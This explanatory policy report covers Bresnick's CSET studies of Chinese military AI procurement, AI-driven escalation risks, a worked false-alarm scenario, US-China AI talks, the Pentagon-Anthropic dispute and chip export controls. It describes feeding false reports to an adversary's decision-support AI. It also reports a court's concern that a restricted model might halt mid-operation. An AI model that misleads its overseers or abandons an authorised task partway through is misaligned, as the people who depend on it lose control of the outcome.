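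The evidence supports a modest version of the claim that China's strategy is working. The PLA has a fast and inexpensive way to try out AI, and thousands of organizations want to take part. It is unknown whether this has made the PLA better at fighting. The statement that the gap with the United States will stay narrow is a forecast, and neither study compares Chinese purchases with American ones.

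The forecast depends heavily on whether the PLA learns from its projects. It can learn from a failed one only if it tests the product properly, records why it failed and tells the next unit that wants something similar. Bresnick listed testing and sharing between units among the PLA's weaknesses in 2024, and the notices do not show whether either has improved. Repeat contracts may mean that some buyers were satisfied, but a large company can win two contracts for unrelated products from different parts of the PLA. If the PLA does not share what it learns, it could end up with hundreds of prototypes that cannot work together.

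### Did Bresnick change his mind?

Bresnick's view changed less than the articles' titles suggest. All the requests in the RFP study date from 2023 and 2024, so the PLA had already published them when *Obstacles* appeared on December 31, 2024. The 2026 article mentions requests from "the last three years" and may draw on some later ones, but much of the difference between the two articles comes from Bresnick reading different sources.

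For the 2024 CSET report, Bresnick concentrated on papers that discussed barriers, so he was bound to find problems. PLA offices have no reason to list their doubts when they publish requests, so anyone who studies those requests will inevitably see ambition. CSET quotes McFaul as telling The Wall Street Journal, in a discussion of the contract study, that "the sheer ambition of what they're trying to do is surprising."

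In articles from 2024 and 2025, Wang and colleagues found PLA writers still complaining of scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who know too little about AI, while the PLA was issuing many of its purchase requests. A military can buy a lot of a technology despite having serious trouble with it, and the trouble may even be a reason to buy.

In 2024, for example, Bresnick named command as an obstacle to using decision-support software well. In 2026, he and his co-authors made the compatible claim that distrust of officers is a reason to want the software.

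Some things in China have changed since 2022, the last year covered by the journal articles Bresnick studied. Companies such as DeepSeek have produced language models that the PLA can request instead of building its own. The PLA has also tried to improve its supply of skilled people. In June 2025, it turned a college for information and communications into a university under its new Information Support Force, with majors that include big data and "intelligent vision." Its graduates will take years to reach senior posts, but the reform addresses a weakness that Bresnick had named.

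The articles do conflict on how much the obstacles matter. The obstacles were the main point of the 2024 article, judging by its title and CSET's summary. The 2026 article is about rapid progress and mentions them late, as a concession. The tone had already changed by October 2025, when Bresnick and McFaul wrote in Foreign Policy about what CSET summarizes as China's rapid integration of civilian technology into its military. Bresnick wrote both later articles with colleagues, so the new emphasis may be partly theirs.

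He also seems to have relaxed his standard of evidence. In 2024, he would not accept Chinese spending as proof of progress. Procurement notices are much more informative than a total budget because they name products, deadlines and suppliers, but they still show only what the PLA wants and pays for. To show that it "is delivering," he would need evidence from the units that receive the products. Wang and colleagues suggest following the PLA's field tests, exercises and deployments to see how often an idea from its journals becomes something that soldiers use.

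## What dangers does he see in a US-China crisis, and what does he advise Washington to do?

Military AI could make a crisis between the United States and China more dangerous even if it works badly. If leaders believed bad advice from a decision-support system, it could help start a war, which is a greater danger than a swarm failing to find its targets. Most of Bresnick's warnings are about inadvertent escalation, in which one side doesn't expect the other to see its actions as escalatory.

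### How AI could make a crisis worse

The speed the PLA wants from AI is an advantage in battle, but in a crisis it leaves leaders less time to check whether a warning is true, call the other side or wait. If each government expects the other to act within minutes, both have a reason to strike first. Letting machines make some decisions would save more time, but then there might be nobody able to stop a mistake.

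China's leaders may also rely too heavily on the software because they distrust their officers. In *China's AI Arsenal*, Bresnick and his co-authors contrast this with the American military, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" from trained and experienced people. If an experienced Chinese officer noticed that a recommendation made no sense, leaders who bought the system because they distrusted their officers would probably believe the system instead. The contrast with the United States is less sharp than it looks, because the American phrase comes from a Pentagon directive on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which would not by itself stop a staff from deferring to its planning software.

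Another danger is that software will misread a government's signals. In a crisis, Washington might move an aircraft carrier as a warning, or delay an exercise to show restraint. The meaning of such an act depends on its context, including private messages that no public source contains. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for systems that would tabulate the time, place and circumstances of events and predict how they will develop. Such a system might treat the carrier's movement as preparation for an attack because similar movements had preceded attacks.

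Cyberattacks on command networks are also risky because officers who lose contact with their forces can't easily tell whether the attacker wants to win a local fight or is preparing a much larger strike. If the same network carries nuclear orders, they may fear losing the ability to retaliate. AI could speed up both the attack and the response. One PLA request describes an "active cyber defense" platform that would trace intruders to their origin and suggest ways to counter them. The platform is meant to help human operators, but an operator in a hurry might still accept a suggestion aimed at the wrong country.

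Only part of this account is based on observation. The PLA has asked for the software, and Chinese officials have refused to talk during crises. They cut military channels after Nancy Pelosi, then US House Speaker, visited Taiwan in 2022, and they did not answer the US defense secretary's calls during the 2023 spy balloon incident. Bresnick infers what leaders would do with AI advice in a crisis. *China's AI Arsenal* contains no example of military AI causing an escalation and no experiment on the question. A useful experiment would give the same crisis to groups of officers with and without the software, make some of its advice wrong, and compare how often each group escalated.

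### A false alarm, step by step

Bresnick and his co-authors warn that a military might flood social media with false signals, or disrupt companies that sell satellite images, to confuse an enemy's AI. They do not work through a case, but these tactics could lead to escalation.

Suppose China and the United States confront each other over Taiwan, and American commanders want to hide where their ships are going. They flood social media with false reports of ships loading missiles at several Pacific ports. A PLA decision-support system collects these reports and estimates how likely an American attack is.

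Before the reports appear, the system estimates the probability of an attack at 1 percent, or odds of 1 to 99. It has learned that such a report is twice as likely to appear when an attack is coming as when it isn't, so each report doubles the odds. After ten reports, the odds are 1,024 to 99, a probability of about 91 percent. This calculation is right only if the reports are independent. If all ten come from one American office, they should count as a single report at most, and the probability should be no higher than about 2 percent.

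The system recommends moving mobile missiles out of their bases before the Americans can destroy them. A staff officer doubts the warning but cannot check it against commercial satellite images, because the Americans have disrupted the supply of those too. China's leaders trust the system more than the officer and order the missiles to move as a precaution. In Washington, analysts see missile launchers dispersing, which could also be preparation for an attack, and the president sends bombers forward. The bombers' movement is real evidence for the PLA system's false forecast, although neither government wanted to escalate.

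Several safeguards would have to fail before this happened. The PLA has its own satellites and radars, and some of its requests describe combining public data with government sources. A competent developer would also check whether many posts have a common origin. A phone call might also end the alarm if someone answered it.

### What Chinese experts fear

Many Chinese defense experts share Bresnick's concern. For his September 2024 Lawfare article, *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, he reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles on AI and future war. Most of the authors worked for the PLA or the defense industry. Almost every article that discussed escalation predicted that AI would make it harder to control.

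Writers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology expect large-scale use of AI to make crises more uncertain and less controllable. Others fear that an AI system might behave unexpectedly and make nuclear command and communications less reliable, or that autonomous weapons could push the two sides toward "infinite escalation." Some also worry that countries racing to field AI will skip proper testing.

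These fears conflict with earlier Chinese confidence about controlling escalation. Official PLA guidance from 2013 treated measured escalation as a possible way to achieve political goals, and Chinese strategists have written about crises as opportunities to seize. That approach makes sense only if Beijing can stop the escalation when it wants to. Bresnick thinks AI may be weakening Chinese experts' belief that it can, at least in conventional conflicts. Chinese theorists were already less confident about controlling a nuclear conflict.

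He cautions that the articles are not PLA guidance and that Beijing shows no sign of changing its approach. The agreement among the authors may also be partly due to how he found their articles. If they came from the same search as his June 2024 study, its nuclear terms favored writers who think about these risks.

In the more recent *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications* (2026), Qi Haotian, who teaches international relations at Peking University, also fears shorter decision times, opaque algorithms and fake videos. Bresnick and his co-authors emphasize the PLA's weak officer corps, but Qi sees the danger in both militaries and in the rivalry itself, which could lead them to "win the race but lose security."

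Qi adds a nuclear danger that comes from AI working well rather than from bad advice. Better sensors and AI may help the stronger side find the weaker side's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then think it has to use its weapons or lose them.

### From talks to competition

Bresnick's advice to Washington began with talks in 2024 and had broadened to military competition by 2026.

| Date | Source | Main advice |
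|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | *China's Military AI Roadblocks* | Discuss limits on AI in nuclear command and control, standards for testing military AI, and confidence-building measures |
| September 2024 | Lawfare article | Raise military AI in official talks, bring together military AI and nuclear experts unofficially, and discuss norms for using AI in crises |
| February 2026 | Probasco and colleagues | Counter Chinese sensors, find new ways of signaling, detect deepfakes, reform purchasing, keep chip controls, continue talks and monitor PLA purchases |
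| March 2026 | *China's AI Arsenal* | Prototype and buy faster, train operators, work more closely with AI laboratories, prepare for AI-enabled deception and continue talks |

In both 2024 and 2026, Bresnick thought binding agreements were unlikely. In 2024, he wanted American officials to find out whether their Chinese counterparts shared the experts' fears, and to explain that uncontrolled escalation would hurt Beijing too. The 2026 study adds that talks might eventually produce minimum technical standards for decision-support systems.

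Probasco and colleagues write that Washington will need new ways to signal if Beijing relies on AI to interpret events, but they do not describe any. One possibility would be to confirm important public signals through a private channel, though that would work only if Chinese leaders trusted the channel more than their AI systems.

### Talks with Beijing

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to CSET's summary of his Foreign Policy article, Bresnick considered the talks a positive step but unlikely to resolve the tensions soon. On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." This was close to the first item on Bresnick's June list, though there is no evidence that he influenced it. The statement does not address the risk that a leader orders a nuclear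 launch because software has wrongly reported an attack, since a human would still be making the decision.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Donald Trump also agreed on a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, which the Trump administration calls "super intelligence," and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, confirmed both in *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The summit produced no formal AI agreement, as *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) points out.

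The arrangements do not restrain either country's AI. Lonergan (2026) writes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that they have no enforcement or verification. Lonergan therefore sees them as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals communicate and understand each other, rather than as arms control.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the dialogue would include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bresnick had suggested standards for testing military systems, a more sensitive subject. According to a longer version of that report, Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

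Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved," according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes beyond the 2024 statement because it covers conventional operations. But Bessent did not define "major" or explain how either country could check the other's compliance. The principle would not have prevented the hypothetical false alarm either, because humans made every important decision in it.

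Qi's proposal for an incident channel would be more useful there. Officials would quickly exchange a few facts, such as when an anomaly began, what it affected, whether there were signs of spoofing and what they had done to contain it. They would not try to solve the whole crisis or assign blame. In the Taiwan example, the PLA could ask about the ten reports before moving its missiles. The Americans might lie, since they planted the reports to hide their ships, but they would have a strong reason to tell the truth once they realized that Beijing expected an attack.

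Military officials held separate crisis-communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November. They discussed adding channels and ways to communicate faster, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). China's defense ministry confirmed the meeting in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026). Neither account mentions AI. Beijing can also leave new channels unanswered when it thinks silence puts pressure on Washington, a weakness Bresnick described in 2024.

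### Moving faster without more danger

*China's AI Arsenal* calls American defense purchasing glacial and welcomes recent attempts to speed it up. The defense authorization act for 2026 removed some sources of delay and made it easier to buy commercial products. Executive orders aimed to reduce duplication and centralize decisions. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to take a "wartime approach to blockers" that delay AI.

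Bresnick and his co-authors think faster purchasing is not enough. Operators need to learn when the software fails, and it must become more reliable, transparent and secure before commanders can trust it. They want the Pentagon to license the leading AI companies' models and also hire engineers and data scientists from those companies. They also suggest new institutions to study information warfare and develop responses to deepfakes.

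This program would probably encourage China to move faster too. Qi writes that each side sees the other's new deployments as pressure to do more. Bresnick and his co-authors ask for both speed and reliability, but they do not say which should take priority when testing delays a useful system, so an official ordered to remove "blockers" may well treat the test as one.

Washington could reduce this danger by adopting some kinds of military AI faster than others. It can move quickly on software that predicts when an aircraft will need repairs or detects deepfakes, because these uses do not shorten the time Chinese leaders have to react. Software that recommends strikes might, so Washington needs to introduce it more slowly and carefully. Talks can continue in the meantime, as they did between Washington and Moscow while both were building nuclear weapons. The United States can therefore adopt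 AI faster and still make a crisis safer, but doing so would probably feed the wider race.

Probasco and colleagues recommend investing in deception against Chinese sensors, but a few weeks later the same three authors warned in Foreign Affairs that deceiving an adversary's AI could cause inadvertent escalation. Both can be right, since a decoy that protects a ship during a war might cause a false alarm before one. They do not say when deception becomes too dangerous. A sensible limit would be to avoid distorting the information that Chinese leaders use to judge whether an attack is coming.

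### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how difficult closer ties with AI laboratories can be. Anthropic refused to let the military use its products for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. After months of negotiations failed, Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. Bresnick and his co-authors called the failure "concerning" and wrote that national security required stronger partnerships "rather than dramatic public spats."

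The courts have since divided over the case. On 27 August 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). The judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. On 25 September, a Washington appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*). Anthropic said it was considering its options, including a review by the full court.

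Both sides cite reliability. Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and many Chinese experts wrote something similar about their own systems. The appeals court accepted Hegseth's concern that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an important operation. *China's AI Arsenal* criticizes the dispute without saying who should have given way, although the military and the laboratories cannot work closely together until they agree on what the models may do.

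### Chip controls

Probasco and colleagues warn that relaxing export controls on advanced AI chips would help the PLA. They found requests for chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and requests to deploy language models, including DeepSeek's, that were trained on American hardware. The PLA can therefore benefit from chips sold to a civilian company by using the models the company trains on them. This is a good argument for controlling sales to civilian firms as well as to the armed forces.

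The requests do not show how many chips the PLA obtained or how much they improved its systems. Many of its projects are small and could run on less advanced hardware. Controls also cannot undo a model's release, though they can make the next model harder to train.

Opponents of controls usually argue that they cost American companies sales and give China a stronger reason to build its own chips, which some of the authors Bresnick studied already wanted it to do. Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips while it tried to develop its own technology, but he also thought it was "probably many years behind." If he is right, controls can still give the United States considerable time. The case for them is strongest for training large models and running them at scale, and weakest for the small projects that make up much of the PLA's experimentation.

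American policy follows the advice only in part. China can still buy the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, with a license. On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its chip export rules, including those for overseas data centers where Chinese customers can rent computing power. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two countries still disagreed about chips after the Shenzhen meeting. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.
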